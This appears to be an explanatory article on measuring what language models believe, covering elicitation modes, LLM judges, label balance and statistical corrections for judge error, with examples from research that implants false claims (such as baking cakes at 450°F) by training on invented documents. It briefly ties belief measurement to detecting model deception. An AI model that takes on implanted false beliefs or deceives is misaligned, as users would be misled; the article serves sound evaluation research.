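# Measuring what language models believe: errors from elicitation, judges and label balance

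## What it means to measure a language model's belief

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). Developers first train it on very large amounts of text and then, in most cases, train it to answer questions and carry out tasks. Researchers often report that a model believes a claim, or that training changed its belief. These reports can matter a lot, because a false statement is a deception only if the model believed something else, and because researchers who deliberately change a model's factual beliefs need to know whether they succeeded.

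In reports of this kind, "belief" means a model's stable tendency to answer, reason and act as if a claim were true. The term does not imply that the model is conscious. Researchers can't observe this tendency directly, so they ask the model questions, label its answers and report the belief rate, which is the share of answers that express or act on the claim.

Three parts of this procedure can each distort the result, either by showing a belief the model does not have or by hiding one it does. The elicitation mode is how the researcher draws out the belief, for example with a yes/no question or a task. The judge is a second language model that reads and labels each answer. Label balance is the mix of answer classes (true and false, yes and no, belief and no belief) in a test set, a training set or a judge's examples.

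### From a claim about cakes to a percentage

Before measuring whether a model believes a claim, a researcher has to decide which parts of the claim count. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained models on invented documents to implant false claims. In one of these, professional bakers recommend baking cakes at 450°F rather than 350°F, with frozen butter and a quarter of a cup of vanilla extract. A model could adopt the higher temperature but still believe that the butter should be soft.

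The model then answers a set of questions. Some are directly about baking, and others test the claim indirectly. For the indirect questions, Slocum and colleagues had the model write code for a smart oven, asked it about temperature-related safety protocols in commercial bakery kitchens, and asked it to estimate a bakery's equipment maintenance budget. The budget question is a Fermi estimate, a rough calculation built on a chain of assumptions. It bears on the claim because how long an oven lasts depends on how hot it runs.

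The same claim can go to the model in many forms:

| Elicitation mode | Example for the cake claim |
|---|---|
| Yes/no question | "Do cakes bake at 450°F? Answer yes or no." |
| Multiple choice | "Which oven temperature suits a standard cake: (A) 350°F or (B) 450°F?" |
| Stated probability | "From 0 to 1, how likely is it that bakers recommend 450°F for cakes?" |
| Rating scale | "Cakes bake at 450°F. Do you strongly disagree, disagree, agree or strongly agree?" |
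| Token probabilities | The researcher reads off the probabilities of "450" and "350" as the next words after "For a cake, preheat the oven to". |
| Free text | "How do I bake a good sponge cake?" |
| Decision or task | "Write the control program for an oven with a cake setting." |
| Bet | "You win $2 if bakers recommend 450°F and lose $1 if they don't. Do you take the bet?" |

In most of these modes, the researcher can also allow or forbid the model to reason in writing before it answers. The modes may not agree. For example, a model might pick 450°F from a list of two options but write 350°F in a recipe. If a report covers only one mode, readers have to guess how the model would answer in the others.

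The choice of questions determines the label balance, which is the share of questions to which a believer would answer "yes". Suppose a test consists of fifty yes/no questions that all amount to "Do cakes bake at 450°F?" A model with a response bias so strong that it always answers "yes" will score 100% and appear to believe the claim firmly. If the researcher rewrites half of the questions so that a believer would answer "no", the same model will score 50%.

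Slocum and colleagues then used Claude 4 Sonnet as the judge. They gave it descriptions of the 450°F world and the 350°F world, along with the question and the answer. The judge labelled the answer as fitting one of the two worlds or as ambiguous, and the researchers discarded the ambiguous answers.

The measured belief depends a good deal on how the judge classifies an answer that never mentions a temperature. For questions about safety protocols, the researchers told the judge that silence about the false claim generally counts as belief in the true one. For Fermi estimates, they told it to treat an answer that uses neither set of facts as ambiguous. Both rules are defensible. A model that has never seen an odd claim won't bring it up, so silence is some evidence of ordinary beliefs. But a model can write a sensible maintenance budget without mentioning temperature, whichever claim it believes,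 so silence there is weaker evidence.

Suppose that 30 out of 100 answers are based on 450°F, 20 are based on 350°F and 50 don't indicate either temperature. If those 50 count as disbelief, the belief rate is 30 out of 100, or 30%. If we exclude them, the same answers give a belief rate of 30 out of 50, or 60%.

### In what sense a model can have beliefs

Measuring a model's beliefs from what it writes fits the interpretationist view, which Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* traces to Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson. On this view, a system has beliefs if its behaviour is complex enough and is best explained by attributing beliefs and desires to it. Its internal make-up is not directly relevant. To believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if it were true, so behaviour depends on both beliefs and desires. A model will write 450°F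 into a cake recipe if it believes that temperature is right and wants to help, but also if it knows better and wants to ruin the cake. A single answer can't distinguish these cases, so a researcher can identify a belief only from behaviour across many situations.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, turned this view into a statistical test. They treat a belief as a hidden number z between 0 and 1, the degree to which the model takes something to be so, and ask whether z alone can predict the model's answers to many different prompts. For a yes/no decision they assume

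logit P(yes) = α + β · logit(z),

where the logit of a probability is the logarithm of its odds. Each prompt has its own α and β. The number β says how closely the answers follow the belief, and α says how far the prompt tips the answers one way whatever the belief is. Take a model that is exactly undecided, with z = 0.5, so that logit(z) is zero. A prompt with α = 0 gets a "yes" half of the time. With α = 1 it gets one 73% of the time, and with α = −1 only 27%. A researcher who used one of these prompts alone would report a leaning that belongs to the prompt.

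They gave each model 16 prompts on 500 cases in each of three fields: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the hidden werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. They then inferred z from the answers about probability and used it to predict the decisions, and did the same in reverse. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked outcomes correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Weaker models did much worse. So good models' answers do seem to reflect something steady that is worth measuring, at least in decisions under uncertainty. However, the method needs many cases to estimate α and β, and a study of one claim about cakes has only one.

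Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, doubt that behaviour alone can reveal a language model's stable beliefs. An economist can make honesty profitable for people by paying them for accurate forecasts, but a language model cannot collect the money and may not be motivated by it. However, researchers have complete access to the model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. A probe, a simple classifier trained on those activations, may pick out a pattern that separates what the model treats as true from what it treats as false. Herrmann and Levinstein set four conditions for calling such a pattern belief-like.

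- Accuracy: the pattern should mostly come out right on settled facts that the model has had every chance to learn. This is a condition on the pattern in general, and it leaves room for a false belief about cakes.
- Coherence: "cakes bake at 450°F" and "cakes do not bake at 450°F" should get opposite readings, a rewording should get the same reading, and the pattern should also work for compound sentences.
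- Uniformity: the same way of reading the activations should work for baking, geography and arithmetic.
- Use: the model should draw on the pattern when it produces text. If a researcher pushes the activation for "cakes bake at 450°F" towards "false", the recipe ought to change.

All four conditions come in degrees, and none is enough alone. In any list of settled facts, many properties correlate with truth, such as being easy to check online, and a probe that detects one of these instead can still look accurate. The conditions apply to internal patterns, not answers, but coherence and use have counterparts in behaviour. The model should give the same answer when the question is reworded, and it should act on that answer.

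Some sceptics reject attempts to measure a language model's beliefs, arguing that the model only predicts the next word. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses a system's goal with its means. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, and humans track the truth in at least some domains because doing so helps them reproduce. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, argue that a belief is defective if it is false, whereas an act of imagining is not. A model fresh from its first training on text may therefore have no beliefs, since its internal states work as they should whenever they match the text, true or not. They argue that later training that rewards truthful answers can make falsehood a defect in those states. If they are right, asking a model the same question before and after that later training may measure different kinds of thing.

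### Whether there is one belief to measure

A more practical objection is that, even if all this is true, there is no single belief behind the answers. Goldstein and Levinstein mention but don't examine the possibility that there may be no determinate fact about how concepts made for human minds apply to these systems. It is also unclear whether the belief would belong to the trained model, to one conversation with it, or to a character that the model plays. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that users talk to a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation, and credits it with "quasi-beliefs".

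Some evidence suggests that a model does not always have one fixed belief about a topic. Smolin and Wilder questioned separate continuations of a model's partial reasoning and found that its beliefs changed meaningfully as it reasoned. Slocum and colleagues describe a model that used a false law of gravity to solve physics problems but could point out the error when asked to criticise a text containing that law, so there may be no answer to what it "really" believes about gravity.

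A well-defined tendency can be measured, well or badly, even if "the belief" cannot, so the objection proves less than it seems to. One such tendency is the share of cake recipes in which a given model, in a new conversation with no special instructions, sets the oven to 450°F. That share is a definite quantity, whatever one thinks about minds. An estimate of it will be wrong if the judge misreads the recipes, or if the sampled recipes all happen to be for pizza-oven cakes. The conclusion is narrower, though, because a researcher who finds a tendency in recipes needs further evidence to claim the same tendency in safety advice.

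### The same result and the right result

Psychologists, who measure things they cannot see, such as personality traits, use the term construct validity for the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. Kearns (2025) applies this idea to AI in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* and insists on separating the construct, the thing of interest, from the indicator, the score meant to reflect it. For example, a model's belief in 450°F is a construct, and a 60% belief rate is an indicator of it.

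Two checks help show whether a test measures belief. A test has convergent validity if it agrees with other tests of the same thing. For example, models that choose 450°F as the temperature for baking cakes in a multiple-choice question should also tend to write it into recipes and give it a high probability. A test has discriminant validity if it does not agree closely with tests of different things. If a model following an instruction to pretend that cakes bake at 450°F scores the same as a model that believes it, the test may be measuring obedience.

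A test is reliable if it gives the same result when repeated, even if that result is wrong. A kitchen scale that always shows 50 grams too much is reliable but not valid. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) reports how steady models' stated probabilities are. When an identical prompt was repeated, the answers had a standard deviation of about 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged over several models and datasets. A second prompt, which told the model it would be scored by squared error, gave answers that differed from those to the first by about 0.12 (the root of the mean squared difference). Chance alone could explain that average difference, since two single answers that each have a standard deviation of 0.10 would differ by about 0.14. For a Llama model on a diabetes dataset, however, the answers moved by only 0.04 when the prompt was repeated and by 0.25 when it was reworded,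 so a test that only repeated one prompt would have missed how much that model's answers depended on the wording.

The 0.04 is random error, which scatters results in both directions and shrinks as the sample grows. With 100 independent answers, a belief rate of 60% has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, and with 10,000 answers about half a point. Systematic error shifts results in one direction, and a larger sample doesn't reduce it. If a judge wrongly counts silence as disbelief, collecting a million answers only makes the wrong figure look more precise. A judge's careless mistakes can also bias the result if one class of answer is far more common than the other. When hardly any answers express the belief, the measured rate is too high because nearly all of the mistakes count answers as expressing the belief when they don't.

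Comparing a model before and after training cancels out a measurement's bias only if the bias is equally strong both times. It may not be, because training can change how a model writes as well as what it believes. Suppose that before training, 10 of 100 answers assume an oven temperature of 450°F, 10 assume 350°F and 80 give no temperature, and that after training the counts are 40, 40 and 20. The model gives a temperature more often, but those answers are still evenly split between 450°F and 350°F. A judge that counts answers with no temperature as disbelief in 450°F would report that belief had risen from 10% to 40%.

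## The arithmetic of unbalanced labels and judge errors

Researchers can calculate some errors in belief measurement with simple arithmetic, without running an experiment. They need to know the mix of items in the test and how often the model or the judge makes mistakes. These errors can be large even when every part of the procedure looks good.

### Accuracy and the mix of labels

Suppose a model has to label 90 true statements and 10 false ones as true or false. If it answers "true" every time, its accuracy is 90% even if it knows nothing about the statements. The score comes from the proportion of true statements in the test, as with the constant "yes" in the cake test.

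Balanced accuracy removes this dependence by scoring the two classes separately. The model calls all of the true statements true, so its sensitivity is 100%. It calls none of the false statements false, so its specificity is 0%. The mean is 50%, whatever the mix. Youden's J puts the same information on another scale:

J = sensitivity + specificity − 1.

J is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for one whose answers are unrelated to the truth, such as one that always gives the same answer. Balanced accuracy equals (J + 1)/2, so the two measures rank classifiers in the same order.

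Cohen's kappa corrects for something else, which is the agreement that two raters would reach by chance. In the notation of *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, where Po is the observed agreement and Pe is the agreement expected by chance,

kappa = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe).

Pe depends on how often each rater uses each label. The model that always says "true" agrees with the answer key on 90% of the statements, but Pe is also 90%, so kappa is 0. J is also 0 for a constant answer, but kappa, unlike J, changes with the mix of labels. For a judge whose sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, J is always 0.8. Its kappa is 0.80 if half of the answers express the belief but only 0.43 if 5% do, although its sensitivity and specificity haven't changed. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* gives an example in which two examiners rated 60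 eyes and agreed on 53 of them. Kappa was 0.18 when 52 of those agreements were "yes", and 0.77 when the 53 agreements were split almost evenly between "yes" and "no".

The choice of measure can change which judge a researcher picks. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) compares two judges on 1,000 answers, of which 83 are violations. Judge A catches 63 of the violations and wrongly flags 133 other answers. Judge B catches 47 and wrongly flags 69. B has the higher accuracy, 90% to 85%, because most of the answers are harmless and B makes fewer mistakes on those. A has the higher balanced accuracy, 81% to 75%. The paper also simulates 100,000 choices among three random judges, each ranking five models. Choosing by balanced accuracy selected the judge with the best ranking in 75% of the simulations, compared with 68% for ordinary accuracy.

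Their advice is about comparing models, and it doesn't carry over to every use of a judge. Judge A flags 196 answers and judge B flags 116, when the real number of violations is 83. A researcher who wants the rate for a single model and plans to publish the judge's uncorrected count would get closer to the true figure with B.

High agreement can also hide errors that all go one way. In a human audit of 60 judgments in *Where Do LLM Ensemble Gains Come From?* (2026), the judge agreed with the final human label 50 times (83%). It never accepted a wrong answer, but it rejected 10 of the 26 right ones, so its sensitivity was only 62%. All ten were paraphrases, alternative names or equivalent units that the judge did not match to the reference answer. A judge of beliefs could easily make the same mistake by rejecting 232°C when the reference answer is 450°F. Conversely, as *From Self-Confidence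 to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out, a judge that accepts most answers will look accurate if most of them are right.

### When "yes" always means belief

A model that always answers "yes" is an extreme case. More plausibly, a model's answers reflect its knowledge on some items and a response bias on the rest.

Take a model that rejects the claim that cakes bake at 450°F. It answers from this knowledge on 60% of the items, and on the other 40% it says "yes" nine times out of ten, whatever the question. Every item in the test is worded so that "yes" means belief in the claim. The share of "yes" answers is then

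0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36.

The researcher would report a belief rate of 36%, and every one of those answers would come from the habit.

Now suppose that the researcher also asks the reverse-worded questions, such as "Do cakes bake at 350°F?" The model says "yes" to these at a rate of

0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.96.

If the model had no response bias, its "yes" rates for the two wordings would add up to 100%, but they add up to 132%. The researcher can also work out how many items the model answered from knowledge and how often it says "yes" to the rest. The habit of saying "yes" adds the same 36 points to each rate, so subtracting one rate from the other leaves 60%, the share of items that the model answered from knowledge. The 36 points come from the other 40% of items, so the model says "yes" to 90% of those.

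If we treat the model as a classifier of true and false statements, its sensitivity is 96% and its specificity is 64%. The difference of 0.60 is therefore also Youden's J, and the balanced accuracy is 80%. Ordinary accuracy would be 93% if nine out of ten test statements were true, and 67% if nine out of ten were false.

Mixing the two wordings in equal numbers removes the direction of the bias but not the guessing. If "yes" to 450°F and "no" to 350°F both count as belief in the false claim, the pooled belief rate is (36% + 4%)/2, or 20%. This is well above zero because half of the habitual answers match the false claim by chance. Publishing the "yes" rate for each wording alongside the pooled rate therefore helps.

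A bias towards "no" hides beliefs in the same way. If a model does believe in 450°F, answers from that belief on 60% of items and says "yes" to 10% of the rest, its measured belief rate would be 64%. The rate would be 96% if it said "yes" to 90% of the rest.

Training can change how often a model says "yes" when it guesses without changing what it believes. Suppose a model that rejects the claim goes from saying "yes" to half of the items it guesses on to saying "yes" to 90% of them. Its "yes" rate rises from 20% to 36% for 450°F and from 80% to 96% for 350°F. The first rise alone could be mistaken for a small success in implanting the belief, but a growing belief in 450°F can't explain the second.

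This assumes that the model falls back on habit equally often for both wordings. That may not be true if the reversed question is harder to read, so swapping the temperatures is probably safer than adding a "not". The 90% is invented, and how strongly real models lean towards "yes" or "no" has to be measured by experiment.

### From the true rate to the reported rate

Free-text answers need a judge, and the judge's mistakes change the belief rate in a way that is just as easy to calculate. An answer receives the label "expresses the belief" either because it does and the judge noticed, or because it doesn't and the judge was wrong:

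reported rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity).

Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.80, and 100 of 1,000 answers express the belief. The judge correctly labels 95 of these as expressing it, but also wrongly labels 180 of the other 900 that way. Almost two thirds of the 275 answers it counts therefore don't express the belief, and the reported rate is 27.5% when the true rate is 10%.

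The same judge gives very different errors at other true rates:

| True belief rate | Reported belief rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 20% |
| 10% | 27.5% |
| 50% | 57.5% |
| 80% | 80% |
| 100% | 95% |

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive the true rate of belief at which the error changes direction: (1 − specificity)/(2 − sensitivity − specificity), or 80% for this judge. The judge overestimates belief when the true rate is lower than this and underestimates it when the true rate is higher. At exactly 80%, the two kinds of mistake cancel out, so the measured rate is right although many of the labels are wrong. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a judge wrongly accepted 8 items and wrongly rejected 16. These errors partly cancelled out, moving the overall rate by only 4 percentage points.

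When a model rarely expresses a belief, the main danger is false alarms, so specificity matters most. Poor sensitivity has the opposite effect and makes the measured rate too low. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a judge that found about a fifth of the defects in conversations with AI agents that handle transactions. If such a judge raised no false alarms and flagged 10% of the conversations, about 50% would actually be defective. The paper offers this only as a rough illustration, since it measured the one-in-five figure on types of defect and not on single turns of conversation. Whatever the exact figure, a low rate from a judge that misses most defects may be far below the true rate. In one test the judge flagged nothing, which is very little evidence of how many defects there were.

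Lee and colleagues recommend undoing the error by solving the equation for the true rate:

corrected rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

In the example, this is (0.275 + 0.80 − 1)/0.75, or 10%. The denominator is Youden's J. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

### Comparing two models

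Researchers who implant beliefs usually care less about a single rate than about the change from before training to after. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same both times, the false alarms partly cancel, and

reported difference = J × true difference.

Suppose that training raises the true belief rate from 10% to 50%. With the judge in the example, the measured rate rises from 27.5% to 57.5%, so a change of 40 points shrinks to 30. The direction is still right, and such a judge would also rank several models correctly. But a smaller difference takes more answers to distinguish from chance, and the number needed grows roughly with 1/J². It is nearly twice as many as with a perfect judge for J = 0.75, and about eleven times as many for J = 0.3.

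If the judge's error rates differ between the models, the reported belief rates can differ even when the true rates are the same. Suppose the true belief rate is 10% both before and after training, but the judge's specificity is 0.95 for the original model and 0.80 for the trained one. This could happen if the trained model often brings up the 450°F claim to reject it, and the judge sometimes mistakes a mention for agreement. The reported rates are then 14% and 27.5%, so training seems to have nearly doubled the belief rate even though it only changed how often the model mentions the claim.

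Unequal errors can just as easily hide a real change. Collot and colleagues assume equal errors in their argument for balanced accuracy, and say that a judge that favours answers from its own model family would break that assumption.

### Estimating the judge's error rates

The correction requires the judge's sensitivity and specificity, which researchers have to estimate from a calibration set of answers that both people and the judge have labelled. They estimate sensitivity as the share of human-labelled positives that the judge also labels positive, and specificity as the share of human-labelled negatives that the judge also labels negative.

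These estimates add uncertainty of their own. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value 95% of the time. Lee and colleagues derive one from an approximate variance for the corrected rate:

variance = [ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁ ] / J².

Here p is the reported rate from n judged answers, and θ is the corrected rate. The specificity q₀ comes from m₀ human-labelled negatives, and the sensitivity q₁ from m₁ human-labelled positives.

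In the running example, with 1,000 judged answers and a calibration set of 100 positives and 100 negatives, this formula gives a corrected estimate of 10%, with a margin of about 10 percentage points. If the researcher ignores the judge's errors, the estimate is 27.5%, with a margin of less than 3 points. This looks far more precise, but the interval of roughly 25% to 30% is far from the true value. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern when they simulated a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, using 10,000 repetitions at each of 21 true rates. The uncorrected intervals almost never contained the true rate, except at a few of the 21 values, while the corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

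Most of the uncertainty in this example comes from the specificity, because most of the answers are negatives, so it helps to label more negatives than positives. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with a pilot of about ten answers of each kind, then using a simple formula to set the ratio of negatives to positives. Here the formula would divide 200 labels into about 168 negatives and 32 positives, which cuts the margin from 10 points to about 8.

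That is still a wide margin, and the researcher might do better without the judge. If people labelled 200 randomly chosen answers and the researcher used only those labels, the margin at a true rate of 10% would be about 4 points. Lee and colleagues work out when the corrected judge does better than human labels alone, assuming it can label an unlimited number of answers. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, the judge does not help at any true rate unless both are at least about 85%. A judge that is right 90% of the time on each class helps only when the true rate is between about 17% and 83%, so a rarer belief requires a more accurate judge. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, none of the seven judges they tested was good enough, though the strongest came close. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, GPT-4.1-mini was already good enough.

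The correction removed most of the bias on Chatbot Arena. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and a tenth of the human-labelled comparisons as the calibration set, the intervals for six models' win rates contained the true value between 95% and 99% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

The calibration set doesn't need the same label balance as the test set, because the formula relies on the judge's sensitivity and specificity. These don't depend on how common the belief is, provided that the judge treats the same kind of answer in the same way in both sets. Two simpler corrections fail because they do depend on how common the belief was in the calibration set. Suppose the researcher calibrates the running example on answers of which half express the belief. The judge labels 57.5% of them as positive, which is 7.5 points too many. Subtracting 7.5 points from the test result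 gives 20%, twice the true rate. The other correction uses the shares of the judge's positive and negative labels that were real positives in the calibration set, which are 83% and 6%. Applying those shares to the test gives 27%, hardly any improvement on the raw 27.5%.

That condition rules out a calibration set of unusually clear answers. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) discusses a case where the items hardest for the judge also count most towards the final rate. Error rates measured on whatever examples are easily available would then be wrong, and so would the correction. The paper proposes sampling and weighting the calibration examples the same way as the test examples.

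The human labels also have to be accurate. In the audit of 60 judgments described earlier, two people who could not see the judge's labels disagreed on eight cases and had to resolve them. In the study of recommenders, the labelling form showed the judge's verdict, which, according to the paper, may have biased people towards agreeing with it. That bias would make the judge look more accurate than it was.

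### When the correction fails

The correction divides by J, so a weak judge magnifies any error in the reported rate. If J is 0.1, an error of 2 percentage points in the reported rate becomes an error of 20 points in the corrected one. If J is exactly 0, the reported rate is the same whatever the model believes, so no formula can recover the true rate from it. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) therefore states its result on the correction's accuracy only for nonzero J.

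Too few labels can cause the same problem. In the study of recommenders, the judge decided whether the products a model recommended were in a shop's catalogue. For one catalogue of films, the study had only three human-labelled examples of items that were not in it. The specificity estimated from them could only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero. A negative rate is clearly wrong, but the same poor estimate could equally have produced a believable number.

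The least obvious failure comes from using one calibration set for two dissimilar models. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this on multiple-choice questions with known answers. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B wrote out their reasoning. A judge, Mistral Large, read it with the final answer removed and decided whether it led to the correct option. Fiedler then estimated the judge's error rates from Qwen's answers alone and applied them to both models, as a researcher might when adding a new model to an existing comparison.

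In biology, Gemma was more accurate by 4.8 percentage points, but the judge's raw labels put it 12.7 points behind. The correction was meant to reduce this error but made it much larger, putting Gemma 33 points behind. The confidence interval ran from 19 to 49 points behind, entirely on the wrong side of zero.

The judge recognised 99% of Qwen's correct reasoning but only 75% of Gemma's. J was 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma. When both models share a calibration set, the specificity term cancels out and the correction divides the raw difference by J. With a J of 0.38, a raw difference of −12.7 becomes about −33. Dividing by a positive J below 1 enlarges the difference but keeps its sign, so if the raw difference has the wrong sign, the correction makes the error larger.

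The same thing happens in the earlier example of a model that mentions the 450°F claim to reject it. The true belief rate was 10% before and after training, but the judge reported 14% and 27.5%. Correcting both reported rates with the judge's specificity of 0.95 on the original model gives 10% and 25%. The correction therefore increases the false effect of training from 13.5 points to 15.

Separate calibration for each model removes this bias, but it can leave too little information to compare the models. In Fiedler's biology test, it gave a difference of −0.2 points, with an interval from −64 to +53. A method called PPI++ did better. It starts from each model's rate in the human-labelled sample and uses the judge's labels only to adjust that rate, giving them less weight the worse the judge is. With the same total number of human labels as the shared calibration, it put Gemma ahead by 14.9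 points. The direction was right, but the estimate was about three times the real gap, and its interval of 6 to 24 points excluded the true value.

In mathematics, the shared correction put Gemma 9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero, although the true gap between the two models was only 0.3 points. PPI++ came within about a point of the truth. Mathematics had looked safer for the shared correction because J was higher for both models and the difference in J was small enough to be chance. Two models with similar J may therefore still not be able to share a calibration set, especially when the real difference between them is small. Fiedler recommends publishing J for each model along with the results.

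These tests concerned correctness rather than belief, and the biology judge was unusually poor. But a shared calibration set is hard to defend in a study of implanted beliefs, because the study compares a model before and after training meant to change its answers. If the researcher can't afford human labels for both versions of the model, it may be better to report the judge's raw figures with a clear warning than to correct them with the wrong error rates.

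### What an audit of equal halves measures

Many researchers check their judge with a small audit. A common design takes 100 answers the judge accepted and 100 it rejected, and has a person label them. Even if the person agrees with the judge on 98 in each group, the judge may accept far fewer than 98% of the answers it should accept.

Suppose that the judge accepted 500 out of 10,000 answers and rejected the other 9,500. Applying the audit's 98% to each group gives this estimate:

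| | Expresses the belief | Does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge accepted | 490 | 10 | 500 |
| Judge rejected | 190 | 9,310 | 9,500 |
| Total | 680 | 9,320 | 10,000 |

The audit shows a 2% error rate among both accepted and rejected answers, but there are 19 times as many rejected answers, so they contain 19 times as many errors. In total, 680 answers express the belief and the judge accepted 490 of them, so its sensitivity is 72%.

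The audit is still useful because agreement among the accepted answers estimates precision, the share of the judge's positive labels that are right. Sensitivity is the judge's detection rate among answers that really express the belief. To calculate one from the other, a researcher has to weight each group of answers by its real size.

The weighted figure is also very uncertain, because it depends on only two mistakes, found among 100 rejected answers. If the person had found one, the estimated sensitivity would be 84%, and with three it would be 63%. Two mistakes in 100 are compatible with a true error rate from about 0.2% to 7%, which puts the sensitivity between 42% and 96%. A person who checked 1,000 rejected answers and found 20 mistakes would narrow the sensitivity range to between about 63% and 81%. The rejected answers therefore need most of the labelling effort.

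Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. Patients with an abnormal scan usually have a biopsy, and patients with a normal one rarely do. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies*, give an invented example with 500 patients. Among those who had a biopsy, the scan had detected 50 of the 55 with the disease, a sensitivity of 91%. Weighting for the patients who had no biopsy lowers it to 57%. They also show that the weighted figure can change a lot with one patient's result, which moves it from 77% to 87% in one version of the example. A published study of a cervical cancer test found no missed cases and reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%, but one missed case would have lowered it to 70%.

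*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of confirmation bias in language models, used the equal-halves design to check its judge. Models tried to discover a hidden rule about sets of three numbers, for example that all three are odd. On each of up to 45 turns, a model guessed the rule and tested a new set of numbers, and the judge decided whether the guess matched the hidden rule. The researchers sampled 100 guesses that the judge had marked correct and 100 that it had marked incorrect, and one researcher labelled them by hand. Judge and human agreed on 198 of the 200. Three other audits of the same design, covering other judgments and a second task, found agreement between 98.5% and 99.5%.

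The judge probably accepted only a small minority of the announcements. Most of the models failed to find the rule in more than half of their attempts, and a failed attempt can contain 45 rejected guesses. If the judge accepted one announcement in 20, its sensitivity depends heavily on where the two disagreements fell. It would be about 100% if both were among the accepted announcements, 84% if one was accepted and the other rejected, and about 72% if both were among the rejected ones. Overall agreement is 99% in all three cases.

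This does not undermine the study's main results. The audit gives good evidence that models the judge credited with finding the rule had nearly always found it. If the judge misses a correct guess, the model may also repeat it on a later turn, so the success can still be counted. But in a study that reports how rarely a model expresses some belief, the missed cases would be the main worry, and this kind of audit would provide little evidence about them.

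### Label balance in research on lie detection

Research on human lies shows on a large scale how label balance affects published accuracy. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 25 years of work on programs that classify people's written or transcribed statements as truthful or deceptive. It combined the results of 3,653 classifiers tested on 97 datasets.

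Some of these datasets contain equal numbers of truths and lies, while others contain mostly one or the other. Loconte and colleagues therefore included the share of the larger class in their statistical model. Their headline figure, an average accuracy of 74.4%, refers to an even split. Average accuracy was 77% with 60% of the statements in the larger class, and 83.6% with 90%. After they also adjusted for differences in data and methods, the odds of a correct answer were about 1.14 times as high for each extra ten percentage points in the larger class.

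A classifier that recognised 74.4% of the truths and 74.4% of the lies would score 74.4% on any mix of the two. The rise therefore suggests that classifiers lean towards the more common answer, though the unbalanced datasets may also differ in other ways. Either way, the higher scores don't show better lie detection. At an even split, the average classifier scores 24 points higher than a program that gives the same answer every time. The lead falls to 17 points when 60% of the statements are of one kind, and at 90% the classifier scores 6 points lower than the program.

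## Experiments that put the same question in different ways

Arithmetic can show how far a habit of saying "yes" would distort a belief rate, but only experiments can show how strong such habits are. The cleanest experiments keep the model and the claim the same and change only the way of asking. When the answers disagree, the model may have no stable belief about the claim, or it may have one that each way of asking measures with some noise or bias. Combining answers from several ways of asking gives a better estimate in the second case, but in the first there is no stable belief to estimate.

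### Sixteen questions about the same patient

Smolin and Wilder designed their experiment to find out whether one belief can account for answers in many modes. One of their cases is a 70-year-old man with no diabetes and no high blood pressure, who may or may not have chronic kidney disease. Each language model answered 16 separate prompts about him. Three asked how likely the disease was: as a number between 0 and 1, on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and as a choice among five ranges of probability. The other 13 asked for a decision. One of these simply asked whether to screen him, and the remaining 12 also spelled out when screening would be worthwhile, for example:

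- Threshold: screen him if the probability of disease is at least 33.3%.
- Costs: missing a case is twice as bad as screening a healthy patient.
- Bet: win 2 points if he has the disease and lose 1 point if he doesn't.

All three descriptions should lead to the same decision. If the probability of winning is p, the bet gains 2p − (1 − p) points on average, which is positive when p is above one third. More generally, a bet that wins r points or loses 1 is worth taking when p is above 1/(r + 1). Smolin and Wilder used r = 2, 4, 9 and 19, which gives thresholds from 33.3% down to 5%.

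As described earlier, their equations put one hidden degree of belief, z, behind all 16 answers. For each decision prompt, β says how closely the answers follow z, and α says how far the prompt itself tips them towards "yes" or "no". The stated probability scatters around z:

stated probability ~ Beta(zφ, (1 − z)φ).

This distribution has mean z, and its spread shrinks as φ grows. It puts z on the ordinary probability scale. Under the equations, the 16 answers are also independent once z is known, so they can be related only through z.

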